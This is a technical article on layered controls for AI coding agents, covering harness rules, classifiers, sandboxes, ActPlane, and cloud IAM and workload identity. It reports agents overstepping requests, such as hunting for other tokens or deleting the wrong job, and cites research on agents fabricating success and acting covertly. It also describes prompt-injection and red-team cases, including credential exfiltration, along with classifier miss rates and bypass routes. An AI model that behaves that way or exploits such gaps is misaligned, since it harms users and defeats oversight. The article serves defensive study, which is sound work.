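# Defence in depth for AI coding agents: cloud identity, network policy and admission control

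## Coding agents, their permissions and the layers around them

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It chooses a tool, runs a command, reads the result and repeats until it judges the task complete. Besides editing source files, agents now call cloud services, read the logs of running systems and change the clusters those systems run on, using credentials that people have given them. A bad command run with a valid credential can take down a service or destroy data that has no backup, whereas a bad suggestion in a text editor wastes only a few minutes.

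Most organisations already have controls that could limit the damage, because they need them for staff and ordinary programs. Cloud IAM (identity and access management) is the cloud provider's system for deciding which principal may do what to which resource. Network policy sets which connections a workload may make or receive. Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs in containers across a pool of machines, called a cluster, and its admission control examines the content of a proposed change to the cluster before the cluster stores it. All three controls sit outside the agent. The argument for relying on them is that a constraint is harder to get past when the agent can neither edit it nor act without going through it.

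*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that holds authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. When an agent is at work, it is not obvious which entity is the principal.

### One repair, from request to cluster

Suppose a developer asks an agent to diagnose and fix a checkout service that keeps failing in staging, the copy of a system where a team tests changes before production. Checkout reads its settings at start-up from a file in cloud storage. A colleague renamed the file yesterday, so each new copy of the service crashes because it looks for the old name. The right repair is to correct one line in the service's Deployment, the Kubernetes object that specifies which program to run, how many copies to run and which settings to use. The agent runs as a workload in the same cluster, in its own namespace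 (a named partition of the cluster).

The request first reaches the harness, the software around the model that passes on its tool calls, keeps the session and applies the agent's own rules. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, uses the word similarly, for the layer that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. The model only returns text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness carries out the call and sends the output back to the model, which uses it to choose what to do next. So far the request has involved two credentials, the developer's login to the harness and the harness's key for the model provider, and neither gives access to anything in staging.

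This loop is awkward to secure. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that whatever a tool returns can influence what the agent does next. The agent also picks its tools and arguments at run time, so nobody can review its behaviour beforehand as they would review a script. Steinder and Franke (2026) add in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that even the length and cost of a run are unknown until it ends.

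The agent first requests the crash log from the Kubernetes API server, which receives requests to read or change the cluster. It presents the token of its service account, the identity a workload uses inside the cluster. The log shows that a settings file is missing, so the agent runs a shell command to search the local copy of the repository for the file's name. The command runs as the operating-system user that owns the harness process and can access whatever that user can, including any password or token stored in a file or environment variable. The search doesn't pass through any cloud or cluster control because it never leaves the container.

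The repository's history shows the rename, so the agent lists the storage bucket to confirm the new name. This requires a cloud API call, and a service account has no access to the cloud provider by default. Workload identity links the service account to a role, which is a cloud identity with its own permissions, and lets it obtain short-lived credentials for that role without a stored key. Those credentials identify the role but not the developer. Finally, the agent sends the corrected Deployment to the API server, again under its service account. The API server authenticates the caller, checks the request against RBAC (role-based access control, the Kubernetes rules on which principal may use which verb on which kind of object), runs admission control and only then stores the change.

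When the same agent runs on the developer's laptop, it acts as the developer instead of under these separate identities. Anthropic says that the agent can do anything the user can do from the command line. The shell command runs under the developer's own account, the storage call under the developer's cloud login and the change to the Deployment under the developer's cluster login, which for a senior engineer may well cover production too. The harness takes a snapshot of each file before the agent edits it, so that the user can go back, but it cannot do that for databases, APIs or deployments.

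### Who, where and what

Cloud IAM determines whether the agent may list the bucket. The provider checks the principal, the action and the resource against its policies, then allows or refuses the call. An agent whose role can only read the staging bucket cannot delete the settings file, even if it concludes that it should. RBAC does the equivalent job inside the cluster. Neither takes the agent's task into account. If the role can also read a bucket of customer records, the agent can read them during a repair that has nothing to do with customers.

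Network policy controls where a workload may connect, and it applies to every program in the workload, including a script that the agent has just written. Podala Narasimha recommends blocking all connections by default, then allowing only the cluster's name service, a gateway through which the agent reaches its tools, and the model provider's address. An agent that has read a password legitimately, or found one, then has few places to send it. However, the connection to the model provider has to stay open, and whatever enters the model's context goes to the provider by design.

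Admission control decides whether a particular change is acceptable. RBAC can allow or forbid an agent to change the size of a Deployment, but it cannot allow scaling in general while forbidding scaling to zero, which switches the service off. Admission control can make that distinction because it reads the proposed object. In the staging repair, it could accept the new file name but refuse the same request if the request also removed every running copy of checkout. Admission control does not apply to reads, so only authentication and RBAC check the agent's request to read the crash log.

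### Mistakes, injected instructions and the agent's own goals

In the staging case, the agent could easily make the mistake of renaming the settings file back instead of correcting the Deployment. If production reads the same bucket and already uses the new name, that would fix staging but break production.

An agent could do this by mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes two kinds of mistake. In the first, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. In the second, it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. The company's internal log has examples of both, and neither involved an attack on the agent. One user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent met an authentication error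 and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

The second source of harm is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The crash log can carry such instructions, since anyone who controls a program in the cluster can write to that program's log. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this has no clean fix. SQL injection, in which a web form's input ends up running as a database command, went away where developers adopted queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database can never execute the data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training a model to favour its user's instructions, or marking outside content as data, makes an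 attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out.

The odds of a successful prompt injection seem to have fallen. In August 2026 Simon Willison, a developer who has long written about prompt injection, discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews tool calls. Willison had doubts. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and if only the scenarios count as independent trials, zero successes is still compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate of up to about 4%. That rate also applies only to prepared attacks, not to an attacker who studies the defence and tries again. Later that month a researcher reported getting past auto mode in a handful of trials, as Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

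Finally, an agent may pursue a goal that neither its user nor an outsider gave it. Anthropic wrote that it tests every model for this before release and did not see it in practice, but that was before the agent incidents of the following summer. Steinder and Franke design for the possibility. They cite research in which capable agents under pressure fabricated success, suppressed signs of failure or acted covertly to avoid abandoning a task. How often this happens in ordinary coding work is much less certain than how often agents make mistakes.

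The uncertainty matters little for the controls outside the agent. The cloud provider receives the same request to rename the file whether the agent misjudged the bucket, obeyed a line in a log or set out to do harm. IAM compares the role, action and resource, so it refuses the request in all three cases if the role has read-only access. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its own classifier: whatever the cause, "the defense is to block the action." Podala Narasimha goes further and assumes throughout that an attacker already controls every tool and argument the agent chooses. A control that works under that assumption also works when the agent is just confused.

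The cause of a refused request can affect what the agent does next. An agent that misread a name may report the error and stop, while one that serves an attacker may try another credential or route. But an agent can also persist without an attacker behind it, as the one that went looking for tokens did, so it makes sense to design controls for persistent agents. Controls that ignore motive still allow harmful actions within the agent's permissions as readily as useful ones. Podala Narasimha concedes that policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but cannot determine whether a permitted restart is wise.

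### Principles from shared computers

This reasoning predates language models. In the 1970s, many people ran their own programs on one large shared computer, and the designers had to assume that some of those programs were faulty or hostile.

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for that setting, two of which matter most here. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, a reason that applies well to coding agents. For the staging repair, the agent needs only to read the logs in one namespace, read one bucket and update one Deployment. The difficulty is knowing this beforehand. Steinder and Franke object that nobody can declare an agent's permissions at deployment if the agent discovers what it needs as it works,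 and for open-ended work they have a point. For a repair confined to one service, a team can start with narrow permissions and let a person widen them after the agent is refused access.

The other principle, complete mediation, requires checking authority on every access to every object, including during start-up and maintenance, because one unchecked path is enough to defeat it. It also requires a reliable way to identify where each request comes from.

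A system can nominally satisfy both principles and still fail. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example from a timesharing company, where a compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user did not have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and its user's, and no way to specify which it was using for each write.

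When a junior developer without production access asks an agent with a broad service account to change production, the agent is in the compiler's position. One remedy is for each request to carry the user's authority along with the agent's, and to allow only what both may do. This stops the junior developer's request but does much less against an instruction hidden in a log, because the user may be an administrator, and then both the user and the agent are allowed to take the injected action. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and relays a stricter rule that while a model processes a party's content, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent repairing staging would lose the right to update the Deployment once it read a log that strangers can write to. That is safe, but it stops the repair unless a person or a separate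 component takes over.

What makes a check worth trusting in the first place? Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, addressed the case of a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run arbitrary programs. It is hard to think of a better description of a coding agent under injection. His answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each reference by any program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. He made three demands on it:

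- It must be safe from tampering, since a check that its subject can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two demands hold.

Anderson then checked Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran without that check, even when acting for a user. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it was too large, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

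The first two demands are the original form of the claim that an agent must not be able to edit the constraint or go around it. The third, that the mechanism be small enough to verify, is harder to meet. No customer can verify a cloud provider's IAM service in Anderson's sense, and the Kubernetes API server is not a small program either. A team can keep the roles and policies it writes small, but it has to take the underlying systems on trust.

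Defence in depth is the usual response to checks that nobody can fully verify. It puts several controls in different places, so that harm requires more than one to fail. Podala Narasimha traces what happens when a planted log line instructs agents to scale checkout to zero. The gateway in front of the tools blocks the call, and if the gateway is misconfigured, admission control blocks it at the API server. This is an argument from design, and the paper reports no measured success rates. The benefit depends on the controls failing independently. If three controls each independently miss one bad request in ten, one in a thousand gets through. But if a single administrator credential can switch off all three, and the agent finds it in one run out of fifty, all three can fail together that often, however good each control is on its own.

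## Controls inside the agent and controls outside it

Several controls can fail together because one route avoids them all, or because one person or program can edit them all. So it matters both where each check runs and who can change its policy. Where a check runs doesn't determine who can change it. An administrator can lock a rule inside the harness so that neither the agent nor the developer can alter it, while a check at the cloud provider offers little protection if the agent's own role is allowed to rewrite its policy.

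Suppose the team doing the staging repair wants a rule that the agent must never rename or delete files in the shared bucket. They could put this rule in six places, listed here from the model outward.

| Enforcement point | Who can change the policy | Actions it covers | Information about the task | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Anyone who can commit to the repository, often including the agent | Anything the model decides to do | The conversation and the repository | The model misreads, forgets or abandons the rule |
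| Approval prompt | The user | Tool calls that no rule has already settled | The user's own intention | The user stops reading |
| Model-based classifier | The vendor, with additions by users and administrators | Tool calls that earlier rules pass on to it | The user's messages and the agent's calls | It mistakes a vague request for consent |
| Harness rules and hooks | Users, project members or administrators | Tool calls and their arguments | Whatever the author wrote into the rule | The same effect happens in another form or inside a script |
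| Operating-system sandbox | Users or administrators | File and network access by every process in the sandbox | Almost none | Permitted access serves a harmful purpose |
| Receiving service | The service's administrators | Every request to that service | Identity, action and resource, sometimes content | The identity has too many permissions |

*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, separates what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting for each, so a team can let it work without prompts inside a narrow boundary. Prompts and classifiers control when the agent must ask, sandboxes and the services that receive its requests limit what it can access, and harness rules do some of both.

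### Written instructions

Most teams begin with a text file in the repository, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness gives to the model at the start of a session. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 84 of these files from 64 popular public repositories and split them into 2,116 statements. About 64% were instructions for the agent to do or avoid something, and the rest described the project. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and human reviewers confirmed a sample of 100.

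Of the 1,361 instructions, 17% concerned only reasoning or style, such as explaining a change before making it, so no control outside the model could enforce them. Another 38% concerned the contents of files, which ordinary code-checking programs handle well. A further 29% matched a single event, such as a push to the main branch. The remaining 16% depended on several events, such as "Run the tests before committing", which requires a record of whether the tests passed and whether any source file has changed since. Such rules appeared in 81% of the repositories.

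A model is not certain to follow written instructions. Agents also increasingly maintain the files that contain these instructions, so an agent may be able to edit the rules meant to constrain it. Steinder and Franke conclude that the platform has to enforce these rules because a prompt cannot.

The study also provides the best argument for keeping part of the policy near the model. Of the 1,127 instructions that a check outside the model could in principle enforce, only 26% named every command and path. Another 64% needed knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9% needed knowledge of the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. Of the rules that span several events, 95% needed project or task knowledge. For example, an operating system cannot enforce "never touch shared data" until someone lists where the shared data is.

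### Approval prompts

Prompting the developer before each risky command puts the decision with someone who knows what the task is for, but people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic found in early 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when the question seems worth reading.

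Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding session and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, which replaces the person with a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

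Anthropic published this when it was making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in a purpose-built environment where they had little to lose. Someone protecting their own production database would probably do better than 13.6%, though nobody has measured by how much. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The artificial environment doesn't easily explain that decline, because it was equally artificial throughout.

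People also switch the prompts off. In June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered a general interpreter such as Python, which can run anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts disabled. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones but also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes off course, which is reasonable as long as they notice the problem before it does damage.

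NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that an approval never carry over to later actions, because an attacker can exploit a legitimate exception afterwards. On its own, this advice would worsen approval fatigue, so it works only where a boundary already allows or blocks most actions and the user has few left to approve.

### Classifiers in place of the user

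Auto mode's classifier reviews only some of the agent's actions. In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, file reads and searches skip the classifier because they are on a fixed list of allowed actions, and edits inside the project directory skip it because version control can reverse them. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. When auto mode starts, the harness also suspends standing rules that it recognises as broad enough to let arbitrary code bypass the classifier.

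The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and tool results, so that a hostile line in a log never reaches the classifier. As a result, the classifier can't trace where a tool call's arguments came from. If the developer never named the bucket, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in the Deployment from one it guessed.

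A fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

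The second pass makes the tool bearable to use but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite a branch's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

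The miss rate also depends heavily on the cases chosen. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test with 128 scenarios about deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing build files. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was and how far the damage could spread. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81%. A model did the labelling with some human checking, and ordinary work contains far fewer dangerous actions, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use. But the reported rates imply that an earlier rule let about 50 of the 115 through before they reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

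Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic failures inserted into real coding sessions, and after changes the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and the two groups of users may differ in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production.

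A classifier can compare an action with the request behind it, which no control further out can do. In one internal case, a user asked for read-only access to billing and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch. A permission check would have let the grant through if the user's credentials allowed it.

Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request does not help when the request itself is hostile. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, in an authorised exercise, persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into the coding agent. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic notes that the instruction came from the user, so defences based on the user's intention had nothing unusual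 to detect. Either a limit on outgoing connections or a file boundary around the credentials would have stopped the attack. By August Anthropic had given the classifier categories of action to refuse even when the user asks for them, including sending secrets outside. This helps, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls into one of those categories.

### Harness rules and hooks

Ordinary code can also check tool calls, and a persuasive log line has no effect on it. Anthropic's harness first applies rules that deny a call, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow it, so a broad denial overrides a narrower permission. For more complicated conditions, a team can write a hook, a program that the harness runs before a tool call. An example in Anthropic's documentation reads the shell command and refuses it if it would delete a whole directory tree.

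The team could use such a rule to refuse the storage program's rename command. It would catch the straightforward mistake every time, but it would miss a script that the agent wrote an hour earlier and that renames the file along the way, because the harness then checks only the request to run the script. NVIDIA says checks on tool calls are insufficient because the harness cannot see or control a subprocess (a program started by another program) once it takes over. Anthropic also says that a denial covers the usual form of a command and is not a security boundary around the program. It refers readers to the sandbox for restrictions that must hold.

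The policy can combine a developer's personal rules, rules in the project's repository, and managed rules distributed by an administrator. Managed rules take precedence over the other two and over command-line options, and an organisation can make them the only rules that apply. Without managed settings or a company login, an extension the developer has installed may approve a call that a rule denies.

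Rules that travel with a repository are dangerous because an attacker may have written them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Anthropic's harness processed a project's configuration before the user had agreed to trust the folder. A hostile repository could therefore include a hook, and the harness, working as written, would run it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by not reading project settings until the user trusts the folder. NVIDIA would go further and block every write by an agent to its own configuration files, with no option for the user to approve one.

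### The operating-system sandbox

To open a file or network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox makes the kernel reject some of these calls from a process and any processes it starts. The limits apply whether the agent typed a command, wrote a script or compiled a new program, since all of them depend on system calls.

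A control outside the agent can reduce friction as well as add it. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, runs commands in a sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working directory and reach only network addresses the user has approved. Permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic introduced the sandbox, because a command that can do little harm doesn't need the user's approval.

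Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists gaps in the defaults, most of which a setting closes:

- Commands can read nearly the whole machine, including stored cloud credentials, unless somebody puts those directories off limits.
- If the sandbox cannot start, the harness warns the user and runs commands without it. Administrators can make this a fatal error instead.
- After a failure inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to retry the command outside. The user has to approve, which brings fatigue back, but an administrator can disable the retry.
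- Developers can add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and no managed setting prevents them.

The sandbox also denies writes to the harness's settings files, so a command inside it cannot loosen its own policy. But it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The harness's file-editing tools, hooks and any servers that supply tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for how agents find and call tools) all run outside it. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes how to enclose the entire harness process instead, which puts all of these behind the same boundary.

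### Containers, gVisor and Kata Containers

An agent that runs in a cluster already runs in a container, which is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel shows a private set of files, processes and network connections. A container uses the host's kernel, whereas a separate machine would have its own. In the staging cluster, the agent's container and a copy of checkout may run on the same machine and send their system calls to the same kernel. If a program inside one container can reach a flaw in that kernel, it may expose the host and every other container on it. This risk matters more for coding agents than for most workloads, because their job is to run newly written code.

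gVisor puts another program in between. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them in a kernel of its own that runs as an ordinary process, so the contained code has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. Kata Containers gives the workload a lightweight virtual machine with a separate kernel, and code that takes over this kernel still has to break through the virtual machine's boundary to reach the host. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation of this kind and treats gVisor as an intermediate step, better than a shared kernel but with different and possibly weaker guarantees.

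Anthropic runs code from its chat product in gVisor on its own servers, while Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, executes code in a full virtual machine. At first the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop out and left code execution inside. Customers' security software, which monitors processes on the host, also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. In Anthropic's experience, the failures were in the parts it had built around the standard components, which themselves held up.

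A separate kernel protects the machine but doesn't stop an agent from using a valid credential. If the agent in the staging cluster holds a role that can rename files in the bucket, the storage service will carry out its rename requests whether they come from a Kata virtual machine or an ordinary container.

### ActPlane: giving the kernel some context

Sandboxes cover many routes but have almost no information about the task. Zheng and colleagues tried to supply some with ActPlane, a system in which an agent reads the project's instructions and translates them into short formal rules. The Linux kernel then enforces the rules through eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel.

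A rule can refuse an operation, kill the process responsible or just notify the agent, and the agent receives an explanation in each case. Rules can also depend on earlier events. For "run the tests before committing", the kernel kills the commit unless the test command has succeeded since the last change to a source file. ActPlane tracks data by labelling any process that reads a sensitive file and passing the label to whatever that process starts or writes. A rule can then block an outgoing connection from a labelled process, even several steps after the file was read.

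ActPlane lets an agent write rules for itself, but these can only add restrictions on the agent and its sub-agents. The agent cannot weaken any rule loaded before it started. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for the preloaded rules. They regard the agent's own rules as help for an agent that is willing to comply but may make mistakes.

The main test used 38 rules from 15 of the repositories. For each rule, a model prepared five traces (scripted stretches of coding work), 190 in all. Two of the five complied with the rule, sometimes in ways that resembled a violation. The other three broke it by a direct tool call, through a script or inside a file that looked harmless. The agent under test then continued for up to five more steps. An outcome counted as correct if the agent returned to compliance after a violation, or finished compliant work without wrongful interference.

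| System | Correct outcomes, of 190 traces | Violations put right, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly stopped, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reviews each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern rules on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, but their results differed when the forbidden effect happened indirectly. On traces where the effect was hidden behind a harmless-looking file, the three tool-level systems detected almost no violations. ActPlane kept detecting violations because the effect still had to pass through the kernel.

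The version without explanations had the same engine in the same place and detected about as many violations as the version with them, 75% against 77%. Yet only 31% of its detections led the agent back to compliance, compared with 98% when the agent was told which rule it had broken and what to do instead. It corrected fewer violations than the pattern rules did, even though it detected about twice as many. Some of this may come from the design of the test, because two-thirds of the clauses in the larger collection from which these 38 rules came only notify the agent, and a notice without a message does nothing.

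ActPlane, which explains its refusals, also wrongly stopped 18 compliant traces, compared with one for the silent version. Almost all of the 18 came from rules that the translating model had made too broad. Plausibly, an agent that understands a refusal obeys it even when the rule is wrong. One round of revision fixed 26 of the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to correct, but the model revised its rules after seeing those cases, so this doesn't show how it would do on new ones.

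Zheng and colleagues built both the system and the benchmark, which they designed to include indirect routes missing from existing tests. A language model judged the outcomes after being given the correct label. The researchers reviewed 50 random judgements and those the judge had flagged as doubtful, and agreed with all of them. With a different model as both agent and judge, ActPlane scored 77.4% and again came first. But the traces were fixed in advance, so these results don't measure resistance to an attacker who studies the rules and adapts.

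ActPlane slowed work only slightly, adding 1.9% to the running time of a replay of an agent's work with 32 rules loaded and up to 8.4% to that of a Linux kernel build with 100. No rule fired during these runs, so the figures exclude the time an agent loses to refusals. On 21 coding tasks chosen because the kernel could check some of their requirements, scores for doing what the user asked rose by about ten points and scores for complying with rules rose by about three.

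The last test used 361 office and system administration tasks rather than coding tasks. In each, following the instructions would cause harm, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. A model wrote each task's rules from the task description alone, and the researchers loaded them before the agent started. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these (74%). It also intervened on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

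Some of the 28 misses involved only a harmful message or harmful text in a file, which ActPlane does not evaluate. In others, the agent acted through another service by uploading a file to a server or changing a database. ActPlane had a suitable rule, but the effect took place in the service's own container, which ActPlane's checks did not cover.

### What the receiving service can add

Those misses are normal in cloud work. When the agent asks the storage service to rename a file, the kernel on the agent's machine handles only an encrypted connection to a permitted address, so at that level a rename looks much the same as listing the bucket. The storage service receives the request itself and can refuse a rename whether it came from a tool call, an old script or a program outside the sandbox.

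The storage service is the best place for the staging team's rule about renaming, because the team doesn't have to foresee how the agent might attempt it. But the service can't protect files on the agent's machine, or anything else outside itself, and it has no information about the developer's request beyond what the team has expressed as permissions.

### How well the central claim holds up

The claim that constraints are harder to get past when enforced outside the agent has two parts, one about routes and one about editing, and the evidence for them is uneven. The ActPlane traces directly support the part about routes, at least for the indirect routes in that benchmark. The part about editing rests more on design and on incidents, such as the repositories that supplied their own hooks. Zheng and colleagues prevented their agent from weakening the preloaded rules but did not compare this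 with a version whose rules the agent could edit, so their results can't show how much the protection contributed.

Controls close to the model are still useful. They can use the user's request to interpret a rule, and they can correct the agent before it spends an hour building on a mistake. The classifier's 0.4% of wrongly blocked calls compares well with ActPlane's 18 wrong stops in 76, although ActPlane's figure comes from traces chosen to be confusing and the classifier's from routine work. ActPlane's own advantage came largely from adding two features of controls inside the agent to a control outside it: rules that a model had interpreted in context, and explanations that the agent could use.

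For the bucket, this suggests using the layers for different purposes. An instruction to correct the Deployment rather than the file can keep the agent from attempting the rename. A read-only role makes the rename fail if the agent tries it anyway.

That arrangement still depends on who can edit the role. An agent may be unable to change a managed harness rule yet still bypass it easily by an indirect route. A cloud permission covers every route to its service, but an agent whose credentials let it change permissions can grant itself permission for the rename. On a developer's laptop, the agent may well have such credentials because the developer does.

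## Cloud identity: what the agent's credentials allow

A cloud provider authorises a request based on the credentials that signed it, so whoever chooses the agent's credentials decides what it can do in the cloud. On a laptop, that is usually a developer who wants to start working.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) says in its guidance on agent access that developers often give an agent their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. These permissions are broad because their designers relied on a person to judge what to delete and when. An agent with the same permissions can make thousands of calls in seconds. AWS advises teams to assume that an agent can use every permission it holds, and to consider how much damage it could do outside its intended job as well as what the job needs.

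### A role of its own

If the agent has a separate role, a team can restrict its permissions without restricting the developer's. The team can also disable the agent during an incident while the developer keeps working, and can see in the provider's log which of them made each call. In its July guidance on least privilege for agents, Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity, with a written purpose and a named owner who handles approvals and incidents. It describes investigations that stall, even with logs, because nobody had settled whether the agent was acting under its own identity, a user's or a mix of the two.

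An AWS role has a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role, and permission policies, which list what the role may do. A program requests the role from the Security Token Service. If the trust policy allows the request, the service issues temporary credentials, which the program uses to sign its calls. These expire after a set time, one hour in AWS's examples, so a copy that leaks into a log is useless the next day, whereas a stored access key works until someone revokes it. An agent can still do a lot in an hour, so expiry does little to limit what it does during the session.

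The separate role also achieves little if the agent can still reach the developer's credentials. Even if an MCP server is configured to use a narrow role, shell commands the agent runs may still pick up the developer's own login. On a laptop, the agent needs both its own role and a sandbox that hides the developer's credentials.

### Workload identity and who owns the link

The agent in the staging cluster gets its role through workload identity. Kubernetes gives the agent's workload a signed, short-lived token that identifies its service account. An administrator has already told the cloud provider to trust tokens from that cluster and has linked the service account to a role, so the provider accepts the token and returns credentials.

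Podala Narasimha lists the mechanisms on the three large managed Kubernetes services. They keep the link in different places:

| Provider | Mechanism | Where the link is kept |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | EKS Pod Identity | An association in EKS, AWS's Kubernetes service |
| AWS | IAM Roles for Service Accounts | The role's trust policy |
| Azure | Microsoft Entra Workload ID | A federated credential on the Azure identity |
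| Google Cloud | Workload Identity Federation for GKE | An IAM policy that refers to the service account |

On Azure and Google Cloud, a "role" is normally a set of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity, while on AWS a role is itself an identity.

Anyone who can edit the link between a service account and a cloud role can give the agent a more powerful identity, so a platform or security team should own that link. The agent should have no permission to change trust policies, federated credentials or IAM policies. By default, anyone who can create a workload in a Kubernetes namespace can also run it under any service account there, and so use any cloud role linked to that account. Permission to create workloads therefore needs the same care.

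This matters even in the staging repair. The agent may update checkout's Deployment, whose fields set both the program that runs and the service account it runs under. A careless or hostile update could therefore run a program with checkout's cloud role, even if the agent's own role can only read. Cloud IAM would accept that program's requests as valid requests from checkout, so admission control has to refuse changes to those fields.

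Microsoft also offers identities made for agents. In Azure AI Foundry, its service for building agents, each agent has its own identity and permissions and gets a scoped access token when it calls a tool. Compass Security, a security company, points out that these identities depend on a parent object called a blueprint, which holds the credentials for signing in, while the identities hold the permissions. Someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to use every identity under it, even though each agent has its own.

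### How AWS decides on a request

AWS refuses every request by default, except those from an account's root user, the all-powerful login that comes with the account. For any other principal, something has to allow the request and nothing may forbid it. AWS (2025) gives the order of the checks within one account:

1. AWS looks for an explicit deny in all the policies that apply. A single match refuses the request, whatever the other policies allow.
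2. Organization policies must allow the action. Resource control policies limit access to an account's resources, and service control policies limit what the account's principals can do.
3. A resource policy, such as one on a storage bucket, may grant access.
4. The identity policy on the role must allow the action, unless a resource policy has already granted it.
5. The permissions boundary, a maximum that a security team sets for the role, must allow it.
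6. The session policy, an optional limit that the caller attaches when asking for credentials, must allow it too.

Only the identity policy and the resource policy grant anything. The others set limits, so attaching another one can never widen access. If the resource has no policy of its own, the result is an intersection minus the denials:

```
effective permissions =
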